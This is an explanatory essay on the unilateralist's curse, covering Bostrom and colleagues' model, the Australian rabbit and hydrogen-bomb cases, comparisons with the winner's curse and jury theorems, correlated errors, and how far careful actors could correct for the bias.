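# The unilateralist's curse and why coordination on existential risks may be harder between nations than within them

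## What is the unilateralist's curse?

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to do something harmful too often when any one member can do it alone, even if every member means well. In the usual thought experiment, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the earth by releasing sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each government studies the question separately. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth concludes that the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead. The average global temperature then drops by almost one degree.

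The case comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), a working paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The journal version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), defines the problem for a situation in which several actors can each take an initiative, an action that one of them can carry out alone but that affects everyone. Each actor decides based on its own estimate of whether the initiative would do good, and the estimates contain errors. If the initiative is in fact harmful, then the more actors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will overestimate its value enough to proceed. The curse is that initiatives are therefore taken too often.

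This definition has five conditions. First, more than one person, company or state must be able to take the initiative without the others' help. A lone actor can also make a mistake, but that mistake has nothing to do with being in a group. Second, the effects must be shared. Third, the actors must care about the common good, which Bostrom and colleagues define loosely as depending partly on the wellbeing of everyone who matters morally, though not necessarily on a simple sum. Fourth, the actors' estimates must be fallible. Fifth, the value of the initiative must not depend on who acts. Sulfate, for example, cools the planet by the same amount whichever country releases it. This last condition excludes much of ordinary politics, since a government may want a weapon for itself but fear a rival having it.

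A unilateralist situation is one in which each member of a group can carry out, or block, an initiative whatever the others think. The group can lean towards action even when none of its members does. Bostrom and colleagues model each actor as equally likely to underrate or overrate the initiative. They compare the result with the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, which says that if people are more often right than wrong, and err independently, their average judgement gets closer to the truth as the group grows. A majority vote follows the middle of the range of judgements, but in a unilateralist situation the highest judgement decides, and it rises further above the truth with every member added.

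The curse does not affect good initiatives in the same way, because if several actors are too cautious about one, another will probably carry it out. The curse is also different from shared optimism. If everyone tends to overrate new projects, even a single actor will launch too many, and removing the other actors would not help.

### Rabbits and the hydrogen bomb

In the mid-nineteenth century Australia had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have brought some in. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner in Victoria, released some on his estate. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home", as well as some hunting. Within six years he told a local newspaper that he had killed 20,000 on his estate. Rabbits crossed the continent in about fifty years. Western Australia built a fence more than 3,000 kilometres long to keep them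 out, but they got in before it was finished (National Museum of Australia, *Rabbits introduced*). Rabbits still cost the country's farmers an estimated $200 million a year.

Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the one clearly harmful case among the historical examples in their 2016 paper. Later genetic work has both strengthened and complicated it. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) shows that Austin's shipment started the invasion. The study sequenced DNA from 187 rabbits, including 62 from mainland Australia. Of those 62, 57 belonged to one closely related group spread over thousands of kilometres, with ancestry from the part of England where Austin's family had collected his animals.

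But ships had carried rabbits to Australia since 1788, and the University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle* reports at least 90 further importations before Austin's. None of those populations became invasive, probably because they were mostly tame domestic animals, whereas Austin's had wild ancestry. So the picture of many people holding back while one went ahead is only partly right. Austin's estimate also looked quite reasonable at the time, because rabbits had been harmless there for seventy years. And he imported them to shoot, not for the common good. The case is good evidence that one person's misjudgement can do lasting harm to a continent, but weaker evidence for the curse in its strict form.

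The hydrogen bomb case fits the strict form better. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, prepared an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how the bomb works. Bostrom and colleagues count four governments that were thought to know the mechanism, each of which had decided not to reveal it. (The judge in the lawsuit that followed put the number of countries with the bomb at five.) The magazine's staff believed secrecy let a security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. They knew publication might help other countries build the weapon, but judged that the benefit outweighed this risk.

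The government went to court to stop them. The ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979) records a sincere disagreement. Erwin Knoll, the editor, was "totally convinced" that the article would benefit the United States. The Secretaries of State and Defense were sure that it would help to spread thermonuclear weapons, and the physicist Hans Bethe testified that it contained design concepts missing from the public literature. After reading all the affidavits, Judge Robert Warren concluded that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals can hold diametrically opposite opinions". He thought that the article could save a medium-sized country some time in building a hydrogen bomb, although the country would still need a large industry and a body of skilled scientists, and he barred publication.

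The ban failed within months. As the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. Then a private citizen, Charles Hansen, explained the secret in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper printed that letter. The government dropped the case, and the article ran in November 1979. Each person who worked out the mechanism, or received a letter explaining it, became another actor able to publish it, and the order against one magazine did not stop them.

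Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publication was a mistake. They are equally cautious about judging Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction. He decided to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. That is a fair example of estimate error, the gap between what an actor thinks an initiative is worth and its true value.

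### The winner's curse

The unilateralist's curse closely resembles the winner's curse in auctions. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces the latter idea to three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971. Several companies bid for the right to drill on a tract of land that is worth the same to all of them. None of them knows how much oil is there, so each relies on its own experts. The experts' estimates may be right on average, but some will be far too high, and a company with such an estimate will tend to win. The winner then pays more than the tract is worth, or at least gets less from it than it expected.

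Max Bazerman and William Samuelson tested this in 1983 on business students at Boston University, in 48 auctions of jars filled with coins or other small objects. Each jar was worth $8. The students underestimated this on average, guessing $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01 because the most optimistic students set the price. The number of bidders also matters. In experiments by Kagel and Levin that Thaler reports, groups of three to five bidders usually made a profit, while groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction, where fully rational bidders would have gained $4.68.

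The unilateralist's curse has almost the same structure as the winner's curse. In both, many people estimate the same unknown quantity, the most optimistic estimate determines what happens, and adding participants makes the problem worse. A bidder can correct for the winner's curse by considering what winning would reveal about its own estimate and bidding less. In principle, someone deciding whether to act alone can make the same correction.

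The two problems differ in what the actors want and who bears the loss. A bidder wants a bargain for itself and loses its own money if it overpays. In a unilateralist situation, the actor is trying to help everyone, and a mistake harms everyone, including those who judged correctly. This probably makes the unilateralist's mistake harder to unlearn. An oil company that keeps overpaying can see the losses in its own accounts, and even people who bear their losses directly learn slowly. When researchers had 69 students play a related bidding game twenty times, with money at stake and feedback after every round, only five learned to avoid the mistake.

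### Free riding, free driving and races

The curse is easy to confuse with problems that come from conflicting interests, the best known of which is free riding. A free rider leaves others to provide something that benefits everyone, so the group ends up with too little of it. The standard example is cutting greenhouse gas emissions, which is expensive for each country but benefits the whole world, so every government would prefer the others to do it.

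In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015), the economist Martin Weitzman drew attention to the reverse problem, in which the danger is too much provision. He called this the free-driver problem. A free driver is an actor who can cheaply set a shared condition, such as global temperature, to its own liking. For example, a single country could afford to cool the planet with reflective particles.

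Free driving differs from the case of the twenty nations in why the countries disagree, though in both cases one country acts and the rest have to live with the result. Weitzman imagines India turning to a sunshade because heat is ruining its harvests, while other countries fear what the particles would do to them. Both sides could be right about their own interests. In the unilateralist's curse, all twenty governments are asking the same question, whether cooling would be good for the world, and some of them have the wrong answer. If everybody learned the truth, the curse would disappear, but free riding and free driving would continue, because better information does not make a sacrifice smaller or give two countries the same climate.

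Races between rivals also differ from the unilateralist's curse. In a race, each side hurries because it gains by being first or fears what will happen if the other side is first, so the value of acting depends on who acts. A race can lead both sides to do something that each considers bad for the world, whereas the curse requires at least one actor who sincerely believes that the initiative is good.

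Real situations mix these problems. Bostrom and colleagues note in their 2013 paper that a self-interested actor can harm the common good either because its interests diverge from everyone else's or because it overestimates what the initiative will bring. Austin's case was the second, since the rabbits overran his own neighbourhood first. Safeguards therefore cannot rely on good intentions alone. If every government acted purely for the common good, there would be no free riders or free drivers, but the curse could still occur.

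### The spoiler case

The reverse problem arises when any one member can block an initiative. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling. The member with the most pessimistic estimate decides the outcome, so the group blocks good initiatives too often. In Norse mythology, the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world will weep for him. Everything does except one giantess, so Baldr stays in the underworld. A play that cannot rehearse without its whole cast has the same structure, as does a treaty that needs every signature. Giving every actor a veto is therefore a poor remedy for the curse, because it replaces a bias toward action with a bias toward inaction.

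### When a mistake is final

The curse matters more when no one can undo the damage. If someone can, the result is wasted effort, and perhaps some people repeatedly starting the project while others keep stopping it. Judge Warren based his ruling on this point. He wrote that a dictator can fall and a legislature can repeal a bad law, but "only when human life is at stake are such corrections impossible."

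Existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, are the extreme case. With most technologies, a society can accept some bad initiatives and still benefit overall from the many good ones. That reasoning fails if a single bad initiative can cause an existential catastrophe, because one actor need only overestimate an initiative's value once to cause a loss that no later success can make up for.

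*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) accepts the theory but argues that institutions already contain the curse in much of ordinary life. For example, a researcher who finds a promising but possibly harmful drug molecule should normally pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch the dangers. Such safeguards grow out of past problems, so Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for new technologies, in areas with little regulation, and for rare disasters of extreme size. Society could not develop safeguards in response to an existential catastrophe, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

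Safeguards therefore have to come beforehand, and they can operate at two levels. National coordination is joint restraint among actors under one government that can make and enforce rules. International coordination is joint restraint among states, which are bound only by what they accept and have no common enforcer. The *Progressive* affair involved both. An American court could order an American magazine not to publish, even if the order did not hold for long, but no court could have given the same order to the other governments that knew the secret. Each chose to stay silent and could have reversed that choice.

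Armstrong is fairly relaxed about the curse at the international level, because long and tedious negotiations force governments to share information and usually bring the powerful ones to a grudging agreement. Bostrom and colleagues are less relaxed, warning that where no international law applies, deferring to national laws would "merely create a new unilateralist situation between nations", in which the most optimistic country decides for all. The question is which view holds for existential risks. That means asking whether any remedies that work within a country can also work between countries and, if not, what prevents them from working.

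## How strong is the effect, and what does it depend on?

A remedy has to achieve more if a group would often go wrong without one. Bostrom and colleagues use a small mathematical model to calculate how often that would happen. An initiative has a true value for the common good, V*, which is negative if the world would be better off without it. Nobody knows V*, but each of N actors has an estimate of it, equal to V* plus a random error, and the errors are independent. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero and otherwise holds back.

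Suppose that V* is −1, so the initiative is harmful. An actor whose error is +0.6 arrives at an estimate of −0.4 and holds back, while one whose error is +1.3 arrives at +0.3 and goes ahead. In general, an actor holds back as long as its error is no larger than −V*, which here is 1. If F(x) stands for the probability that an error is x or less, each actor holds back with probability F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, the probability that all N actors hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. In every other case at least one of them goes ahead, so the probability P that the initiative happens is

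P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

To quantify the effect, Bostrom and colleagues assume the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of estimates then fall within one unit of the truth, and a value of −1 means the harm is about as large as a typical error.

| Number of actors | Chance that at least one goes ahead | Highest estimate, on average | Chance that the average estimate is above zero |
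|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | −1.00 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% | +0.03 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 58% | +0.16 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 82% | +0.54 | 0.08% |
| 20 | 97% | +0.87 | 0.0004% |

Own calculations for V* = −1, like the later figures that have no named source.

Bostrom and colleagues write that the chance of a harmful project going ahead passes 50% with four actors, though the exact figure is 49.9%. With twenty, the number of nations in their sulfate example, the project is almost certain to go ahead. On these assumptions, about three of the twenty governments would wrongly favour it, so a split of nineteen against one would have fewer governments in favour than expected. Actors are counted by separate decisions, so a government that decides for all its laboratories counts as one actor.

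They also prove that P rises towards certainty as N grows. F(−V*) is normally below 1, so multiplying it by itself enough times brings the result as close to zero as one likes. The exception is F(−V*) = 1, which means that no actor ever makes a large enough error to mistake the initiative for a good one. If errors never exceeded two units, for example, an initiative worth −3 would never happen, however many actors there were. The curse therefore applies only to initiatives that a sincere actor could plausibly misjudge. Some harms probably fall outside it, such as poisoning a river, because no well-meaning government would believe that this helps the people who drink from it.

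The actors in this model naively take their own estimates at face value. More careful actors would require a higher estimate before acting alone. Real people seem to make some allowance, but usually too little, according to eight experiments in *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024).

### Good initiatives and Condorcet's theorem

If the initiative is instead worth +1, a lone actor wrongly holds back 16% of the time, the same rate at which it wrongly launches the harmful one. Five actors miss the good initiative only if all five wrongly hold back, which happens about once in 10,000 cases, but the chance that at least one of them launches the harmful initiative is 58%.

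More actors therefore mean fewer missed opportunities but many more harmful launches. If a lone actor faces one initiative worth +1 and another worth −1, it gains 0.68 on average from the pair. Five independent actors gain 0.42, and twenty gain only 0.03, because twenty well-meaning actors will almost always carry out both initiatives, and the harm from one nearly cancels the benefit of the other.

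Condorcet's jury theorem, by contrast, applies when a group combines its judgements. When twenty governments average their estimates, the errors that are too high largely cancel those that are too low, and the average mistakes a harm for a benefit only about four times in a million. The errors don't cancel when each government acts on its own estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces figures by James Smith and Robert Winkler for a related problem, in which a manager always picks the project with the highest estimate. The highest of two standard normal errors is 0.56 on average, the highest of four is 1.03 and the highest of ten is 1.54. With four actors, the largest error is typically just enough to make a harm of 1 look like a benefit.

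Twenty governments can together have nearly perfect information about an initiative and still be almost sure to get the decision wrong, because each acts on its own judgment instead of pooling what it knows with the others.

The comparison makes voting look somewhat better than it is. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that larger groups are more reliable, but that the popular conclusion that huge groups are infallible depends on unjustified premises. They also see a basic tension between independence and competence, both of which most jury theorems require of voters. The figures of four in a million and 97% both depend heavily on independence.

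### When actors share their mistakes

Governments read many of the same scientific reports and may rely on the same climate models, so they will sometimes be wrong together. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of shared errors with two estimates that are each equally likely to be too high or too low. The chance that at least one is too high is 75% if the estimates are independent, but only 50% if they always err in the same direction.

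Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, extend this to groups of any size. They study committees that approve or reject proposals. One of their rules accepts a proposal as soon as a single member approves it, which is the unilateralist situation. Each member's error has a shared part and an individual part, and the correlation measures how much of the variation comes from the shared part. Li and Hai prove that the one-approval rule accepts proposals less often as the correlation rises, and that at full correlation the group behaves like one member.

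With a correlation of 0.5, their formula gives a 41% chance that at least one of five actors launches the harmful initiative, down from 58% if the actors are independent. For twenty actors, the chance falls from 97% to about 65%, roughly the same as for six independent actors. That is a large reduction, but 65% is still four times the chance for a lone actor. Adding actors also continues to raise the risk, and Li and Hai show that at any correlation below 1, the chance that a bad proposal passes approaches certainty as the group grows.

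A correlation of 0.5 is plausible, at least for AI models. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks, such as checking facts and reviewing computer code. The correlation between openly available models from different families averaged about 0.6. This figure is only a rough guide to governments, which could be more or less alike than the models and differ in ways that models do not.

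Shared errors also make majority voting less effective, because a group cannot average away a mistake that all its members make. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, a majority would approve the harmful initiative about 8% of the time, even with an unlimited number of voters. Deciding together would still be far safer than acting separately, but the gap is smaller than the table suggests.

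### Harm, spread and bias

The chance that at least one actor goes ahead depends on how large the harm is compared with the typical error in estimating it. Halving every actor's errors would lower that chance from 97% to 37% for twenty independent actors, while doubling them would raise it from 58% to 84% for five.

Making the initiative more harmful reduces the chance of a launch, just as shrinking the errors does. Twenty actors launch an initiative worth −2 in 37% of cases and one worth −3 in only 3%, because the greater harm is harder to miss. For twenty actors, the average loss (the harm multiplied by the chance of a launch) is largest when the harm is about 1.4 times the typical error. Harm of that size is large enough to matter, but at least one actor will probably fail to notice it.

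Better judgement helps, but each actor's judgement has to be very good. The essay *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, about groups that campaign on behalf of AI systems that might have minds, describes a hypothetical case in which ten organisations each judge a difficult plan correctly 90% of the time. All ten avoid the mistake only about 35% of the time. If outside criticism and internal checks raised each one's reliability to 97%, all ten would avoid it about 74% of the time.

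The essay also points out that the actors most prone to error will act alone most often and will probably also carry out the project badly. A group's safety therefore depends heavily on its least careful member. In the group of twenty actors whose errors are half the usual size, replacing one with an actor whose errors are twice the usual size raises the chance of a harmful launch from 37% to 55%.

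Requiring two actors rather than one to start a harmful initiative is a much weaker safeguard in large groups than in small ones. It lowers the chance that the initiative goes ahead from 58% to 18% in a group of five, but only from 97% to 85% in a group of twenty, because an actor with a mistaken idea can usually find another who shares it in a large group.

All of this assumes that actors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. Optimism would make the problem worse. If everyone overrated initiatives by half a unit, a lone actor would launch the harmful one 31% of the time and a group of five 84% of the time. General pessimism would help, but might not be enough for a large group. If everyone underrated initiatives by a full unit, a lone actor would launch the harmful one only 2% of the time, but a group of twenty would still do so 37% of the time. In a note to their 2013 paper,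 Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse could usefully offset a group's pessimism, but suspect that this is rare. There is also some reason to expect optimism, since people tend to overrate their own ideas and the person best placed to launch a project is often the one who thought of it.

### Second chances

The model covers a single decision, but in practice an actor that holds back can reconsider. If five governments reviewed the harmful project once a year for four years, with fresh and independent errors each time, the risk would be the same as for twenty governments deciding once, or 97%. Real reviews would reuse much of the earlier data and many of the same staff, so they would repeat some errors and the risk would be lower, just as it is when governments share errors with each other. Even so, a government that decides against the project can change its mind at the next review,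 but it may be unable to undo a decision to go ahead.

Waiting should also improve the evidence. Stickler et al. (2023) model a group whose members gather partly shared evidence and decide once they are confident enough, and find that early decisions are less likely to be correct. This is a problem in a unilateralist situation, where the first member to go ahead decides for everyone.

If people can undo a mistake, the case for holding back may disappear. Suppose that others stop every harmful initiative after it has done a tenth of its damage. Twenty independent actors then gain 0.90 on average from one initiative worth +1 and one worth −1, while a lone actor gains 0.83. With permanent damage, the gains were 0.03 and 0.68. On these assumptions, the larger group does better as long as others stop harmful initiatives before they do about a fifth of their damage. This supports a good deal of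 freedom to experiment in ordinary areas such as business and software. But someone has to notice the harm in time, and Bostrom and colleagues warn that the bad consequences may arrive before anyone does.

### Why rare catastrophes are harder to judge

The worst initiatives are safe from the curse when their harm is certain, because it is then too obvious to miss. With a rare catastrophe, however, everyone may agree on how terrible the outcome would be and still disagree widely about its probability. Armstrong argues that the curse "bites harder" here because there is so little data. Analysts have to rely on theoretical models, and different models lead to very different conclusions.

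Even small probabilities matter when billions of lives are at stake. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* gives the example of a one in 50 million chance of killing six billion people, which is at least as bad as the certain death of 120. If a second analyst thinks the chance is ten times higher, the equivalent becomes 1,200 deaths. A project expected to save 500 lives would look worthwhile to the first analyst and unacceptable to the second, although both would call the risk tiny.

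Such disagreements can result in projects that do far more harm than good. Suppose that a project's expected harm is a hundred times its expected benefit, and that estimates of the harm are typically off by a factor of ten in either direction. Each actor has about a 2% chance of judging the project worthwhile. With twenty independent actors, there is a 37% chance that at least one will.

Scarce data could also have the opposite effect if it led everyone to rely on the same one or two models. The actors would then share most of their errors, and the group would be little more dangerous than a single member, though voting could not correct a mistake in the model itself. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the risk. In either case, governments would learn little from experience, because a government that takes what it believes is a one-in-50-million risk will almost certainly survive,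 even if the true risk is a thousand times higher.

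## Would careful altruists avoid the mistake without talking to each other?

The figures so far are for actors who take their own estimates at face value. A more careful actor would notice that its decision matters only if everyone else holds back, since otherwise the initiative goes ahead anyway. If the others do hold back, they have probably judged the initiative harmful. So before going ahead, the actor should ask how good the initiative would look to someone who knew that all the others had decided against it.

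Careful bidders correct for the winner's curse in the same way, which economists call bid shading. Bostrom and colleagues propose this correction for unilateralist situations. In a spoiler case, an actor about to block an initiative should suppose it is the most pessimistic member of the group. Actors can make the correction without communicating, which is useful if they don't know who the others are or if the information is too dangerous to share.

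### How much caution is enough?

Bostrom and colleagues work out the correction for a simple case. The values of initiatives follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, so good and bad ones are equally common. The actors' errors in estimating these values are independent and follow a bell curve of the same width. Every actor knows all this, and knows that the others also go ahead only if their estimate is above a shared threshold. The threshold that gives the best average result is 0 for one actor, 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

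To see where 0.54 comes from, suppose one of two actors estimates an initiative's value at exactly 0.54. Most initiatives are worth close to zero, so a high estimate is probably too high, and on these assumptions the best guess is half the estimate, or 0.27. A lone actor would therefore go ahead. But if the other actor has held back, that actor's estimate must be below 0.54, and this evidence lowers the best guess to zero.

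With a threshold of 1, four actors launch an initiative worth −1 9% of the time, compared with 50% if they take their estimates at face value. They also miss an initiative worth +1 about 6% of the time, which almost never happens without the higher threshold. Their average total gain from one initiative of each kind rises from 0.50 to 0.85, compared with 0.68 for a lone actor. So extra actors can help even if they never communicate, as long as all of them are careful.

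### Why following your own judgement is not an equilibrium

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines what fully rational altruists would do. It uses mathematics from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), a study of juries that must be unanimous to convict.

In the post's example, a group of scientists has accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery could help people build a weapon or develop defences, and a single paper is enough to make it public. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad for the world. Each scientist has a private impression of which it is. Suppose these impressions are right 75% of the time. The scientists all want the same outcome but can't talk to each other.

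The post looks for an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no scientist could do better by changing only their own. Suppose three scientists each follow their own impression, and one of them has a favourable impression. Her choice matters only if the other two stay silent, which would mean that both have unfavourable impressions. One of these cancels out her own, and the other leaves a 25% chance that publication would be good. She should therefore stay silent, so following one's own impression is not an equilibrium. With fifteen scientists, the chance falls to about one in 1.6 million.

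But if everyone reasons like this, nobody ever publishes, and scientists can no longer learn anything from each other's silence. A scientist with a favourable impression then has only that impression to go on, and since it gives a 75% chance that publication would be good, she should publish. Never publishing is therefore not an equilibrium either, at least when a single impression is accurate enough to justify publishing.

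The solution is for scientists with favourable impressions to publish with some probability, g, and for the rest to stay silent. If g is high, the silence of the others is strong evidence against publishing, and if it is low, their silence means little. In equilibrium, this evidence exactly offsets a scientist's own favourable impression, so she has no reason to prefer either choice. A colleague stays silent with probability 1 − 0.75g if publication is good and 1 − 0.25g if it is bad. For fifteen scientists who want to publish whenever the chance of a good result is above 50%, the balance is

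[(1 − 0.25g) / (1 − 0.75g)]^14 = 3

The left side measures how strongly fourteen silent colleagues point towards harm. The 3 on the right is the strength of one favourable impression, which is three times as likely if publication is good as if it is bad. The solution is g ≈ 0.15, so a scientist with a favourable impression publishes about 15% of the time. (The game has other equilibria, but the post concentrates on this one, in which all the scientists follow the same rule.)

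| How fifteen scientists decide | Chance of publishing if harmful | Chance of staying silent if good |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own impression | 99% | almost 0% |
| Each publishes 15% of the time on a favourable impression | 43% | 18% |
| One scientist, chosen beforehand, decides for all | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Own calculations from the post's model.

Careful reasoning prevents the worst effect of the curse, near-certain harm in a large group. As the number of scientists grows, each becomes less likely to publish, and the chance of a harmful publication tends to about 42% instead of 100%. The chance of missing a good one tends to about 19%. But the fifteen scientists still make the wrong decision about 30% of the time on average, compared with 25% for one scientist alone. The post calls rational unilateralists "still rather lousy" and recommends that they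 collaborate, since majority voting quickly brings the chance of a mistake close to zero.

The scientists could also demand more confidence before publishing, but this mostly replaces one mistake with the other. If they required a 70% chance that publication would be good, a very large group would publish a harmful discovery only 12% of the time but suppress a good one 69% of the time.

Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that if identical actors who can't communicate all adopt the best rule they could share, none of them can improve the outcome by breaking it alone. Well-meaning actors therefore need no enforcement to keep to the rule. However, if the rule involves randomising, one actor can also break it without making the expected outcome worse. One of the fifteen scientists could publish on every favourable impression, and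 the expected result would stay the same as long as the others kept to 15%. If all fifteen did so, the result would be the one in the first row of the table.

Armstrong also points out that actors with different roles could probably do better than actors who all follow the same rule. The third row of the table is an example, but the scientists would have to agree in advance on who decides.

### Strong evidence and weak evidence

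The need to randomise comes from a simplification in the post, where every impression is either favourable or unfavourable and all are equally strong. In *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, Duggan and Martinelli (1998) let the strength of the evidence vary continuously. The jurors in this model generally use a fixed cutoff, much like the threshold in Bostrom and colleagues' model, and this cutoff is the best rule they could all share.

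The simplification makes the results look much worse. For example, twenty actors with normally distributed errors might face an initiative that is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. If they consider only whether their estimates are above zero, and randomise as the scientists do, they launch the harmful initiative 32% of the time and miss the good one 12% of the time. If they instead go ahead only on an estimate above about 1.9, the figures fall to 4% and 2%. An estimate of +2 is much better evidence that the initiative is good than an estimate of +0.1, and with a high threshold only actors with strong evidence go ahead.

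This good result depends on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. If they are more common, a very high estimate may be a mistake, and a high threshold gives less protection. This is a concern for new technologies, where an actor can be badly wrong because its whole model of the risk is wrong.

### Could rational actors disagree at all?

A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann seems to offer a simpler way to avoid the mistake. Aumann proved that if two rational people start with the same beliefs, and each knows the other's current probability for some claim, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, the two probabilities must be equal. Governments that met these conditions would all reach the same estimate, so none would be more optimistic than the rest.

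Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this helps much in practice. Real actors often start with different beliefs, and finding out what everyone honestly thinks can be as hard as sharing the underlying data. The LessWrong post replies that different starting beliefs aren't quite enough for the curse to persist, especially if the actors' impressions are accurate. Suppose one of the fifteen scientists was 90% sure from the start that publication would be good, and also has a favourable impression. If the other fourteen follow their own impressions and all stay silent, she should still conclude that the chance that publication is good is only about one in 177,000. Different starting beliefs therefore matter less than whether she takes the others' silence into account.

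Even a little communication may help more than this reasoning. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that requiring unanimity can lead jurors who can't talk to each other to convict innocent people and acquit guilty ones. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) shows that if jurors can communicate before voting, it can be rational for them to vote honestly, and that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other voting rule. Duggan and Martinelli note that if each juror's impression is simply favourable or unfavourable, a single straw vote is enough to share everything they know.

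### Do people reason this way?

Jury experiments are a fairly direct test. If conviction requires unanimity, one vote to acquit decides the outcome, just as one paper does in the HIV example. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent should consider that her vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. She should therefore sometimes vote to convict, against her own evidence.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested jury voting in the laboratory with groups of three or six. Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction of the subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. This is roughly what the theory predicts for individuals, but according to the LessWrong post, it predicts the groups' decisions less well. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger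 juries, also found people voting against their own information, but generally less often than Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicts.

Oil companies may do better. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, studied bids for unexplored offshore tracts in the United States between 1954 and 1970. A model in which a tract is worth the same to every company fitted the bids better than one in which its value differs from company to company, so the winner's curse was a real danger. The LessWrong post calls the companies' bidding "impressively rational". The auctions took place before the Atlantic Richfield engineers' 1971 account of the winner's curse, so if the companies were adjusting their bids correctly, they had probably learned to do so from experience rather than theory.

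The evidence from another bidding game is less encouraging. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) reanalyses an experiment that Charles Holt and Roger Sherman published in 1994. A buyer makes one offer for a company whose value only the seller knows. The company is worth 50% more to the buyer than to the seller, who accepts any offer that is at least what the company is worth to them. If the seller accepts, the buyer should realise that the company is probably one of the less valuable ones.

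Suppose a company's value to its seller is equally likely to be anything from 1.50 to 6.00, and the company is worth one and a half times as much to the buyer. The buyer offers 3.00. A naive buyer expects the company to be worth 5.63, which is one and a half times the middle of the range. But the seller accepts only if the company is worth 3.00 or less to the seller, so the companies the buyer actually gets are worth 3.38 to the buyer on average.

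Holt and Sherman chose three ranges of values so that this oversight would make naive buyers offer too much in the first, too little in the second and the right amount in the third.

| Value to the seller | Rational offer | Naive offer | Average offer in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 to 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.56 | 3.78 |
| 0.50 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 1.00 to 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.03 |

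The average offers were close to the naive ones, and in the first two cases they were even further from the rational offer than the naive ones were. A preference for high or low offers can't explain this, because buyers offered too much for some ranges and too little for others. The buyers also didn't have to guess how the seller would behave, since a computer played the seller using a strategy they knew. They seem to have missed what an acceptance would reveal about the company.

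Cohen and Li report that the mistake also appears when there is no seller and people turn over a card to learn the value. It largely disappears when researchers present a simplified version as a choice between lotteries, so that people no longer have to imagine what each outcome would reveal. This suggests that even careful actors may fall into the unilateralist's curse, because avoiding it requires them to imagine what each outcome would reveal.

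Experience helps, but slowly and perhaps only in familiar settings. Cohen and Li note that the winner's curse persists despite high stakes and moderate experience, and fades only among extremely experienced bidders. In one experiment, managers from construction firms with experience bidding for real contracts did no better than students. They may have had rules of thumb that worked in their own business but didn't transfer to the laboratory.

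The jury results are better than the bidding results, and both are consistent with the partial correction that Lewis, Allen and colleagues found in their experiments on the curse itself. People often correct somewhat, but it would be unwise to count on a full correction, especially from a government facing a decision for the first time.

### What an actor would have to know

The unilateralist's curse therefore applies to actors who rely on their own judgement without considering what they could learn from the others' restraint. Good intentions, a large group and fallible estimates aren't enough to produce it. Bostrom and colleagues include the condition that "each agent acts on her own personal judgment" in their abstract, but informal accounts often leave it out.

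To correct fully for the curse, an actor would need to know roughly how many others could act, how accurate their estimates are and how far they share its errors. It would also need to know how the others decide, which may be harder to find out. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each of four careful actors should act only if it estimates the action's value to be at least 1. But if the other three act whenever their estimates are above zero, the fourth should require about 2.5, because their inaction means that all three estimates were below zero. If the other three would never act, their inaction gives the fourth no information, so it can act on any estimate above zero.

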